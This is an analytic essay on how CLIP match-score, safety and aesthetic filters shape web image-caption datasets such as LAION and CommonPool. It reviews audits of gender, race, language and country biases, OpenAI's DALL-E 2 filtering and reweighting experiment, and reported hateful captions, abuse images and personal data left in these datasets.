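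T-MARS greatly improved ImageNet accuracy. With no further filtering, a model trained on a sample of 64 million pairs from LAION-400M classified 26.3% of ImageNet's images correctly. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary match scores gave 25.7%, while keeping the half chosen by T-MARS gave 32.5%. On a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0%, against 27.3% for ordinary match scores. However, performance on tests of matching images with captions fell from 32.8% to 29.4%.

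T-MARS also corrects only one of CLIP's biases, because it still uses CLIP to score pairs. In the sample of 500, it discarded 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the words printed in the image matched the caption. But it discarded 76 of the 234 pairs whose pictures matched their captions and contained no words.

### Typical pictures

A picture may also score highly because it is a typical example of what the caption names. Liu, Liang and colleagues studied this in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026), using AI-generated images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as horses and aeroplanes. They classed a real picture as typical if it was the closest match to at least one other picture in its category, and as unusual otherwise.

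Generated images with high CLIP scores were more similar to the typical pictures than to the unusual ones by three measures. On the measure with the largest gap, average similarity was 0.839 to the typical pictures and 0.805 to the unusual ones. Part of that gap probably isn't due to CLIP, since Liu and colleagues also found that generated images in general tend to be closer to the typical group.

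The study's training results are stronger evidence that selecting by CLIP score can do harm. A model already trained on ImageNet was trained further on a million generated images. Its accuracy was 71.9% with randomly chosen images and 62.6% with the images that CLIP scored highest. But the "captions" in this study were category labels, and nearly all the images already fitted them. Web data contains many more mismatched pairs for a filter to remove, which is probably why selecting by CLIP score helps with web data even though it lowered accuracy in this study.

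More generally, we should expect less variety when the picture influences selection. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a new version of ImageNet, called LAIONet, by searching LAION-400M's captions for the names of ImageNet's categories, without looking at the pictures. LAIONet has 822,000 images in 915 categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and in almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied.

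Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to the people who checked ImageNet's pictures. A short caption leaves most of a picture's content open, so choosing by caption can only favour certain pictures to the extent that their captions differ. Someone who sees the picture can reject it for looking odd. In symbols, for images x that share a caption t,

p(x | t, kept) = p(x | t) × P(kept | x, t) / P(kept | t)

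If selection depends only on the caption, all images with the same caption are equally likely to be kept, so the mix of images with that caption stays the same. A match-score filter keeps the images that score above a threshold and drops the rest, which can change the mix. Suppose 100 images are captioned "bread", and 60 show sliced loaves and score 0.29, while 40 show flatbreads and score 0.27. A search for the word "bread" returns all 100, but a filter with a threshold of 0.28 keeps only the loaves, even though every caption is correct.

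Shirali and Hardt supported their explanation with three versions of a later ImageNet test set, which differ in how strongly human checkers agreed that each picture belonged in its category. The versions with more agreement had less varied pictures. This evidence concerns human checkers, so applying it to CLIP is an inference. LAION-400M's pictures were more varied than ImageNet's even after a CLIP filter with a threshold of 0.30, so such a filter seems to leave more variety than ImageNet's selection process did, though presumably less than the raw pool had.

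### English and CLIP's other known faults

CLIP's scores also depend on the caption's language. In CLIP's *Model Card*, OpenAI advises using the model only in English, because it did not deliberately train CLIP on other languages or test it on them. An accurate Thai caption may get a low score just because CLIP learned very little Thai. LAION's builders reduced this problem by using a multilingual model, but filters that apply OpenAI's CLIP to every caption remove non-English captions at a higher rate than English ones.

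OpenAI also warns that CLIP's training data over-represents the people and societies most connected to the internet, who tend to be younger, male and in richer countries. If match scores reflect resemblance to that data, pictures of other people and places are likely to score lower.

CLIP's developers reported some of its biases when they released it. They tested it on 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance race, gender and age. CLIP assigned each face the best match from a list of labels. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender, four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned a non-human label to about 14% of Black people's faces and to less than 8% of faces in every other racial group. It assigned a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Unlike the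 non-human labels, the crime labels were assigned more often to white faces (24.9%) than to Black faces (16.4%).

The results depended heavily on which labels were available. CLIP gave 35% of children aged three to nine either a crime label or a non-human one. The share fell to 4.3% once the developers added "child" to the list. In another test, on photos of members of the US Congress, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

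These tests are relevant to filtering because CLIP picks a label by comparing match scores. They show that the scores reflect racial and gender associations as well as what is in the picture. But the results don't translate directly into filtering errors, because the tests compare labels with each other, while a filter compares a single caption's score with a fixed threshold. A photograph that matches "gorilla" better than "Black man" could still pass the filter with a correct caption. The Congress test suggests a more ordinary problem, in which the caption "executive" might score slightly lower for a woman than for a man. Because so many pairs score near the cutoff, that difference could exclude some of them.

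OpenAI cited this sensitivity to labels when it put deployed uses of CLIP out of scope. It said that every application needed testing with its own fixed set of categories, and that untested, unconstrained deployment could be harmful. Web filtering has no such fixed set.

In the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that "through curating with CLIP, we also incur its flaws and model biases". They defended the choice on the grounds that humans could not check data at that scale, that an open dataset lets outsiders study such problems, and that the dataset was meant for research. This defense is fair for research, but it does not cover Stable Diffusion or Midjourney.

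## Whose images and captions the filter removes

Premise 3 is that filtering by match score removes some people and places at a higher rate than others. CLIP's known biases make this likely, but confirming it requires counting each group's image-caption pairs before and after filtering. Hong and colleagues did this in their 2024 audit of CommonPool. Their results support the premise strongly for language and fairly well for country and gender, but are mixed for race. The audit doesn't show how much of each difference comes from CLIP's biases and how much from differences in the captions.

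### How the audit worked

Hong and colleagues used the small version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs. They scored every pair with the larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's builders had done, which left 3.84 million. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs in the raw pool that the filter keeps. If the filter treated all groups alike, every pass rate would be close to 30%.

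CommonPool doesn't record who appears in its pictures or who wrote its captions. The researchers had to infer this from whatever each pair contained:

| Evidence | Method |
|---|---|
| Words in the caption | Search for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion |
| Faces | Guesses of gender and age by Amazon's Rekognition software, for 11,000 images with a single face |
| Faces (second method) | Comparison of CLIP's vectors for the same faces with its vectors for photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender |
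| Language | Automatic language detection, for 100,000 captions |
| Web domain | Country endings such as .uk, for all 12.8 million pairs |
| Server location | A database of internet addresses, for about 770,000 pairs |
| Type of website | Categories from the internet company Cloudflare, for about 400,000 pairs |

The search patterns include none for disability, which few captions mention.

### Words in captions

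Captions containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. One possible reason is that a photograph rarely shows a person's sexual orientation. For example, a caption about a gay rights bill may accompany a picture of a parliament building, and CLIP could give that pair a low score even though the caption suits the article. Some toxic-language detectors mistake such words for insults, but CLIP was not trained for that task.

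This result compares identity words with each other, but captions that mention people can pass the filter much more often than the average pair does. Of the captions containing "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the rate for the whole pool. Part of the reason is that these captions are mostly in English, which CLIP handles best, and that a caption that mentions a woman is more likely to describe the picture than a file name or a slogan is. A search for these words would count the pottery photograph's caption "Woman selling clay pots" but not "handmade clay pots, free delivery", although both belong to a picture of the same woman. Keyword searches therefore measure how the filter treats captions that mention a group, which can differ from how it treats pictures of that group.

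Keywords are also ambiguous. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis after finding that these words mostly described clothes. They kept "straight", which may often describe hair or trousers.

The audit also looked for stereotypes by comparing, for each common word, the pass rates of captions that combined it with a word for women and captions that combined it with a word for men. The difference most favoured women for words including "queen", "girl", "asian" and "valentines". It favoured men for words including "technology", "career", "person", "tall", "mature", "comfortable" and "texas". If these differences are real, the filter is more likely to remove a caption that mentions a woman and technology than one that mentions a man and technology. Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter ranks image-caption pairs partly by how well they fit stereotypes.

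Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers picked the widest gaps among many words, and a word needed to appear in only 100 captions to qualify. If a word appeared in 50 captions about women and 50 about men, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points. "Texas" and "comfortable" fit no obvious stereotype and may be examples. The gaps for "career" and "technology" are more credible, since they resemble the associations that OpenAI found when it tested CLIP on photographs of members of Congress.

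### Faces and exclusion amplification

Face detection measures more directly who is in the pictures. Rekognition labelled more faces male than female in the raw pool, and the pass rate was 3.8 points higher for male-labelled faces than for female-labelled ones. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already rare in the raw pool.

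For a common group A and a rarer group B, with pass rates p_A and p_B, the effect on their relative numbers is

ratio after = ratio before × (p_A / p_B)

A filter that passes both groups' image-caption pairs at the same rate leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, however many pairs it discards, but one that passes the more common group's pairs at a higher rate increases that group's share of the data.

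Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The ratio therefore rose from 1.421 to 1.639, which means that the male pass rate was 1.639 / 1.421, or about 1.153, times the female one. Since the two rates were 3.8 points apart, the female rate must have been about 3.8 / 0.153, or 24.8%, and the male rate about 28.6%. Applied to the 11,000 images, these rates give approximately the following numbers:

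| | Male-labelled | Female-labelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 6,455 | 4,545 | 1.42 |
| Pass rate | 28.6% | 24.8% | 1.15 |
| Images after filtering | 1,845 | 1,125 | 1.64 |

The effect looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. The male surplus grew from 42.1% to 63.9%, which means the female share of these faces fell from about 41% to 38%. The pass rates for male and female faces are both below 30%, so pictures of a single face did slightly worse than the average pair regardless of gender, perhaps because many portraits have only a name as their caption.

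The second method, which used CLIP's own vectors, gave a similar result. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male-labelled faces (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 female-labelled ones (24.9%), a gap of 2.7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Both methods used the same images, so their agreement makes the gender labels more trustworthy but does not replicate the result on new data.

Among the youngest faces, those labelled female were more numerous and passed the filter more often than those labelled male. Above age 20, both patterns reversed, so the filter removed older women and younger men at higher rates. The more common gender at a given age also tended to pass more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be reproducing the make-up of its unreleased training data, in which the same groups were probably common.

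Among racial groups, Black-labelled faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino-, white- and Asian-labelled ones. This does not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification, which would predict the highest pass rate for white-labelled faces because they made up 66.8% of the faces in the raw pool. The rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. The filter therefore lowered the ratio of white people to Black and Latino people and raised the ratio of white people to Asian people.

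This result does not contradict OpenAI's tests, in which CLIP attached non-human labels to Black people's faces more often than to other people's. Those tests made CLIP choose between labels instead of scoring how well a picture matched its own caption. The low rate for Asian-labelled faces could partly reflect captions in Asian languages, but the audit cannot test that explanation because it did not compare races within a single language. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. On photographs with known answers, the labelling method identified race correctly 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

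### Language and place

The largest measured difference is between languages. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed. If the overall rate was 30%, only about 20% of captions in other languages passed, and the English share rose to about 57%. The ratio of English to other captions more than doubled, a much larger shift than the one between men and women. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and rarer languages generally had lower ones.

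Hong and colleagues argue that this result casts doubt on the multilingual part of LAION-5B. The audit did not test the multilingual version of CLIP that LAION's builders used to score non-English captions, so that conclusion needs separate evidence.

The filter also tended to favor Western websites. The country domains with the highest pass rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. Ranking by server location gave a similar result, though a website's server may be far from the people who run it. Among popular news sites, American and British ones passed much more often than those from other countries, and many of the sites with the lowest rates were non-Western.

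Among English captions alone, these differences were smaller, some disappeared, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Much of the apparent bias against non-Western places is therefore a bias against languages other than English, and a filter built on a good multilingual model could recover many of the lost pairs. The cause of the bias makes less difference for a later model trained on the current filter's output, because when the filter discards a photograph of a Thai market for its Thai caption, the training data loses the picture as well as the words.

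### Which websites pass

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, about 20 points above the next category of website. Companies that sell photos through a search box have a strong reason to describe each one literally, with captions such as "Woman selling clay pots at outdoor market". Online shops and Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to each other, were also among the individual sites with the highest pass rates. Pinterest and WordPress supplied many image-caption pairs but did not have especially high pass rates.

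The filter therefore gives extra weight to pictures that someone is trying to sell. Hong and colleagues point out that this could matter in copyright disputes, because an image generator trained on stock photographs may compete with the companies that own them. They found the same tendency at the New York Times, whose pairs passed well above the average rate. (Popular news sites in general did better than average, but Cloudflare's much broader category of news and media sites did worse.)

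A match score wasn't designed to detect harmful material, and the audit shows that it does so unreliably. About 1% of the pairs that Cloudflare could categorise came from sites it associated with pornography, nudity, extremism, violence or weapons. All 4,104 of these pairs had passed the safety filter that CommonPool's builders applied, and 1,038 also passed the match-score filter. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, that would be about 33 million pairs.

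That estimate counts pairs by website, and the researchers did not inspect the images, so some of the 33 million could be harmless. They read the captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, of which 11 (about 5%) passed the match-score filter. That rate is far below the average, perhaps because many explicit captions advertise something other than what the picture shows.

### Biased scores or poor captions

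The audit relied on software to guess which group each person belonged to, and the software makes mistakes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test by CommonPool's builders, about 14% of the faces Rekognition detected were not faces, and it missed about 6% of the real ones. Rekognition also recognises only two genders. Random errors would mix the groups together and make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Errors related to the match score are more worrying. If the software tended to label blurry faces female, and blurry pictures tended to get low scores, the female pass rate would fall even if CLIP treated clear pictures of men and women identically.

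A more serious problem is that a group's pictures may come from websites with worse alt text. The filter could then remove more of the group's pairs simply because more of its captions were bad. In simplified form, a group's pass rate is

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where q is the share of its captions that describe their images well, a is the pass rate for those good captions, and b is the pass rate for the poor ones.

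Suppose half of the captions for pictures of men are good, and the filter keeps 50% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones, so 30% pass overall. If the filter applies the same rates to pictures of women but only 40% of their captions are good, 26% pass. The filter has no gender bias, but it still produces a gap of four points. Now suppose that half of the women's captions are good as well, but CLIP scores the good ones slightly too low, so only 42% of them pass. The overall pass rate for women is again 26%. An audit that only counts pairs before and after filtering cannot distinguish these two cases.

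The results for LGBTQ+ terms could have a similar explanation. Words such as "lesbian" are common in the titles of pornography, and explicit captions had a very low pass rate. If enough explicit captions got through CommonPool's safety filter, they could lower the average pass rate for captions containing those words, even if CLIP scored ordinary captions about gay people fairly. Hong and colleagues did not report pass rates for these words excluding explicit captions.

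Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' data may come from websites with better alt-text practices, and that checking this across CommonPool is infeasible. They argue that the disparities matter whatever their cause, because people train models on the filtered datasets, and those models will be trained on fewer examples of the groups that the filter removes.

This defends premise 3 well, since that premise is only about rates of removal. It gives less support to the wider argument that a filter model passes on its own biases. Any competent filter would remove captions that don't describe their images, so if poor captions explain the whole gap, better captions would close it and replacing CLIP with a less biased model would not.

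### Lessons from text filters

Builders of language models also filter web text, and researchers have audited those filters for longer. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large text dataset whose builders had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. Of the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to be on removed pages. They read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist removed a good deal of legitimate writing, but most of the sampled pages were what it was designed to catch.

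Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Hong and colleagues tried the same dialect detector on image captions but could not interpret the results, probably because the detector was trained on tweets.

The closest parallel to CLIP is the quality filter OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3. That filter scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores.

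Because these characteristics tend to go together, Gururangan and colleagues used a regression to separate them. With the others held constant, schools in fully rural counties scored about 7 points lower than schools in fully urban ones, while a doubling of local house prices added only about 1 point. Together, the characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. The researchers then compared the filter with other standards of quality. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and its scores for English-test essays depended much more on the assigned topic than on the examiners' marks. These results make it hard to argue that the filter scored richer schools higher simply because their articles were better.

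Differences in topic can explain part of such a gap. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million websites that included a page about their creators. Sites from Asia tended to score badly, partly because many sites from Eastern Asia sold equipment, a topic that several filters ranked low. But even after the researchers controlled for topic and length, every language detector gave sites from Asia the lowest scores. Some detectors mistook English text for another language when it contained foreign names, and others penalised pages that mixed English with a local language.

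If CLIP behaves similarly, better controls would shrink but not eliminate the gaps in Hong and colleagues' audit. But image and text filters do not always share biases. Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters gave slightly lower scores to websites by people in less prestigious jobs, while Hong and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction for image captions.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the newest text audit, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl and added human judgement. Among sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Because these percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they greatly overstate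 how often the list would flag such mentions on the web as a whole.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which probably made the filters look worse than they are. Still, asking people what a filter should have kept is the right kind of check, and Hong and colleagues' audit of CLIP did not include one.

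### Separating the two explanations

Checking every caption in CommonPool is infeasible, but a sample would be enough. Researchers could draw image-caption pairs from the raw pool, all in one language and from similar websites, and ask people who cannot see the match scores to rate how well each caption describes its image. The raters would also record the apparent gender of anyone pictured, which would reduce the dependence on Rekognition. If the gap between men and women disappeared among pairs with the same rating, poor captions would be the likely cause. If it remained, that would suggest CLIP was the cause. Reliably detecting a 3.8-point gap would take roughly 2,100 pictures of each gender, which is manageable.

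A second experiment could hold the caption fixed and change only the person. Researchers could edit the pottery photograph to show a man at the stall, then score both versions against "Person selling clay pots". Any consistent difference in score across many such pairs would come from CLIP, although edited photographs might not represent the web very well.

*DebFilter* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators less biased, used CLIP to score generated pictures of people in various jobs against three texts: one naming only the job, one adding "male" and one adding "female". Pictures of men tended to match the neutral text better, while pictures that the method had changed to show women matched the female version better. This suggests that CLIP associates a plain word like "sheriff" more closely with men. Since alt text often leaves out gender, correct captions for pictures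 of women in such jobs may score slightly lower. The test did not apply a filtering threshold, so it is unknown how many pairs this would remove.

No later audit appears to have repeated the before-and-after count with a different image-text filter. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines a dataset that LAION had already filtered, so pass rates cannot be calculated from it. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), which proposes a new filter, warns that filtering can favour popular or dominant views and suggests filtering some subgroups less strictly than others. A lower threshold for captions of women would recover useful data if the gap exists because CLIP scores good captions too low, but it would mostly let in more bad captions if the gap exists because captions of women are worse.

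## Filters for safety and for beauty

Besides scoring how well a caption fits its picture, builders use filters that score the picture alone. Safety filters remove sexual or violent pictures, and aesthetic filters keep pictures that people are likely to find attractive. Both can change how often different groups of people appear in the training data. One test of a safety filter is among the few published comparisons of image generators trained with and without a filter.

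### The DALL-E 2 experiment

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI reported that it removed violent and sexual images before training. For each category, its staff wrote a definition, collected a few hundred images that did and did not fit it, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled images the classifier had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and images similar to ones it tended to miss, which reduced misses.

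OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all the bad images, even if they also removed many good ones. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. Unexpectedly, it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the other model produced more men than women.

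OpenAI then compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.915). OpenAI suspected two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, for example by mistaking harmless pictures of women for sexual ones.

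As with the gender gap in match-score filtering, counts alone cannot show which cause is at work. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, and the filter always catches 90% of the sexual ones:

| Invented case | Sexual pictures | Sexual pictures removed | Harmless pictures removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 18 | 29 of 980 (3%) | 47 |
| Women, if more of their pictures are sexual | 100 | 90 | 27 of 900 (3%) | 117 |
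| Women, if the classifier is biased | 20 | 18 | 98 of 980 (10%) | 116 |

The two explanations predict different effects on a prompt like "a ceo". If the filter removes more pictures of women only because more of them are sexual, harmless pictures of women and men survive at the same rate, so pictures of female executives should mostly survive. If the classifier is biased, it also removes ordinary pictures of women. The result for "a ceo" therefore points somewhat towards biased classifiers, but the evidence is weak because removing sexual pictures could also make a generator less likely to draw women in general.

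OpenAI gave no counts for the "a ceo" images, and an 8.5% fall in the ratio seems too small to explain such a large change. The filter may have removed more women from business pictures than from the dataset as a whole, or the generator may have amplified a small change in its data.

Even so, the experiment is close to a proper test of inheritance. The two models had the same raw data and settings, and the filter removed too little for the difference in dataset size to matter much. The result supports the claim that a filter can change whom a model portrays. But OpenAI tested classifiers for sex and violence, so the result does not show that filtering by match score has the same effect.

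### Correcting the balance by reweighting

OpenAI tried to restore the balance of the data without putting the removed images back. Its simplest example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. A filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Counting each remaining dog photograph twice during training restores the original balance.

Real images don't come sorted into categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find the imbalances. It took equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and the classifier learned to estimate which dataset an image x had come from. Each image in the filtered dataset then received the weight

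w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

Because the two samples were the same size, this ratio shows how common such images are in the unfiltered data compared with the filtered data. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered photographs and 1/3 of the filtered ones. The probability that a dog photograph came from the unfiltered sample is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat photograph a weight of 0.75, so each dog photograph counts twice as much as each cat photograph.

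OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, because a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rules instead of the broad kinds of picture they removed too often. The classifier was a linear model that took the vectors of a small CLIP model as input, so it could probably correct only imbalances that those vectors capture.

OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, and its behavior on the prompts that had shown a problem became much closer to the unfiltered model's. The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions to within about 1% of their original levels.

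Reweighting cannot replace the variety in the removed images. If a filter removes 90% of the pictures of women in some setting, each remaining picture must count ten times, and if it removes all of them, there is nothing left to reweight. Reweighting is also meant only to match the original dataset. The unfiltered model already produced more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and OpenAI did not try to correct that bias in this work.

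### Looser filters for DALL-E 3

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for important subcategories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI reported that this gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. It again named sexualised web images and biased classifiers as possible causes of the original bias.

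The system card does not report how much the looser filters helped. In an early trial, the people in the model's pictures tended overall to be white, young and female, but that average covers all kinds of request, so it is weak evidence about a prompt such as "a ceo". The early model also sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, from harmless prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. The looser training filters may have contributed, but OpenAI did not report a test of that.

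OpenAI relied on later safeguards to deal with such images. When a classifier detected a suggestive output, the system generated the picture again and steered it away from similar results. On prompts chosen to provoke suggestive images, the rate of such outputs fell to 0.7%. A developer with good checks on a model's outputs can filter its training data less strictly and so remove fewer harmless pictures, but it has less control once others run the model themselves.

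### What safety filters missed

Audits of open datasets have mostly found the opposite error, in which harmful material stays in the data. LAION used CLIP to label each image in LAION-400M as unsafe, uncertain or unlikely to be unsafe, so that users could filter the data further. In a 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues searched the dataset for harmless words such as "aunty" and "Desi" (a term for people and things from South Asia) and got pornographic images.

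The search tool also used CLIP, so it might have exaggerated the problem. Birhane and colleagues therefore selected all the captions containing particular words and checked whether the caption or the image's web address included any of a short list of terms, such as "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot":

| Word in the caption | Captions | Share with a listed term | Of those, marked unsafe by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
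| Desi | 34,516 | 34% | 164 of 11,782 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 918 of 10,658 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 273 of 2,761 |

These shares are probably too high. "Hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses, and if the check matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo". But the searches returned explicit pictures, and LAION's marker labelled most of the suspicious "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe.

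For a rare word like "Desi", filtering out pornography can leave a model with few examples to learn from. If the 34% figure is right, a filter that misses the pornographic pairs leaves them as about a third of the word's examples. A filter that removes them leaves about 22,700 examples among more than 400 million pairs, and one that also removes harmless pictures leaves even fewer.

Hateful captions also get through the filters. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) used software to detect hateful, targeted and aggressive language in 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The software flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions. The rate was about 15% higher in LAION-2B-en, or about 12% higher by the researchers' more cautious comparison, which used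 the closest ends of the two margins of error. At a rate of 0.344%, LAION-2B-en would contain about 8 million such captions.

The software uses a broad definition of hate. For example, it rated a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants as 90% likely to be hateful. This broad definition affects the size of both estimates more than the comparison between them.

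Birhane and colleagues suggested that LAION might have drawn on worse parts of the web for the larger dataset. They also noted that it had lowered the match-score threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. If the lower threshold was responsible, the stricter filter had been removing some hateful captions as a side effect. Researchers could test this by measuring the rate again among the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score above 0.30, since LAION published the match score of every pair.

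*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later version of the study, compared the hateful captions with the ratings of LAION's newer safety classifier, which scores only the image. About 6.3% of the images rated unsafe had captions that were probably hateful, against 0.24% of those rated safe. Because far more images were rated safe, these figures and the overall rate imply that more than half of the hateful captions would survive the safety filter. Some described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, so a filter that ignores captions cannot detect them.

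### Abuse images and personal data

LAION has said that it used its own filters to remove illegal content before releasing its datasets. But Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported images of child sexual abuse (child sexual abuse material, or CSAM) in LAION-5B. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel was chief technologist, used digital fingerprints of files to identify illegal images. The researchers identified more than 1,000 after checking only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). LAION took its datasets offline, and Thiel told Fortune (2023) that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market".

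LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, that August, after working with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION compared the dataset with its partners' lists of known material and removed 2,236 links, as 404 Media reported. The Decoder describes this number as an upper limit because many of the links had probably stopped working. The limit applies only to material on the lists, which cannot include images that no one has reported.

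The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million of LAION-5B's pairs. People couldn't check a large enough sample to reliably find images this rare, yet even a few are serious because they record crimes against real children. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on the original.

CommonPool's builders tried to protect privacy by blurring faces instead of removing pictures. In their 2025 privacy audit, Hong and colleagues looked for missed faces by running a second face detector on 100,000 random images and checking by hand those in which only the second detector had found a face. They found that 854 of these images contained a real human face, which suggests that the blurring software missed faces in between 100 and 119 million images across all of CommonPool. This estimate is a minimum because both detectors could miss the same face.

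Most of the missed faces were very small, which would make many of them hard to identify. They were also darker and apparently younger, on average, than the faces the software had blurred. Darker pixels can result from poor lighting as well as darker skin, so the audit does not establish a racial gap. In a test by CommonPool's builders, about 24% of the areas the software identified as faces were not faces, and it missed about 9% of the real ones.

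Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates in a sample of 12.8 million pairs. They matched details with LinkedIn profiles and other public sources to confirm that 168 images showed real people's CVs, and estimated that the full dataset has at least 136,000 such images. Some CVs listed disabilities, religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The filters for sexual content and copies of test images were not designed to remove such documents.

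### Measuring both errors

A safety filter can wrongly remove harmless pictures of a group and wrongly keep harmful ones. For each group g, the two error rates are

wrongful removal rate = harmless pictures of g removed / all harmless pictures of g

miss rate = harmful pictures of g kept / all harmful pictures of g

You can't tell from a group's pass rate how many harmless pictures a filter removed or how many pornographic ones it kept. Suppose that 60 of a group's 1,000 pictures are pornographic. A perfect filter removes those 60 and passes 94% of the group. A filter that removes 60 harmless pictures and keeps all the pornography also passes 94%. OpenAI's counts of "woman" and "man" have the same limitation, and so does reweighting to make the counts match.

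LAION reported that its newer safety classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 images labelled by people, which means about 117 mistakes. That figure doesn't show how many were wrongful removals or whose pictures they involved. A better test would have people label samples of the kept and removed pictures from each group. Extremely rare material, such as abuse images, would still have to be found by checking files against lists of known ones.

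### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

People can usually agree on whether a picture is pornographic, but they agree much less about beauty, so a beauty filter's errors are harder to define. Its results depend on whose ratings it learned from.

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes the best-known filter of this kind. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP turns the picture into a vector v, and the predictor calculates

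score = w · v + b

Training on human ratings sets the weights w and the constant b. The caption has no effect on the score. Schuhmann tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but chose the simple one because he and his colleagues preferred the pictures it ranked highly.

LAION scored all 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B and released subsets based on the scores. About 600 million images, or a quarter, scored at least 5, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on them. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney used the same subset to refine its generator. About 625,000 images, or one in 3,800, scored at least 6.5.

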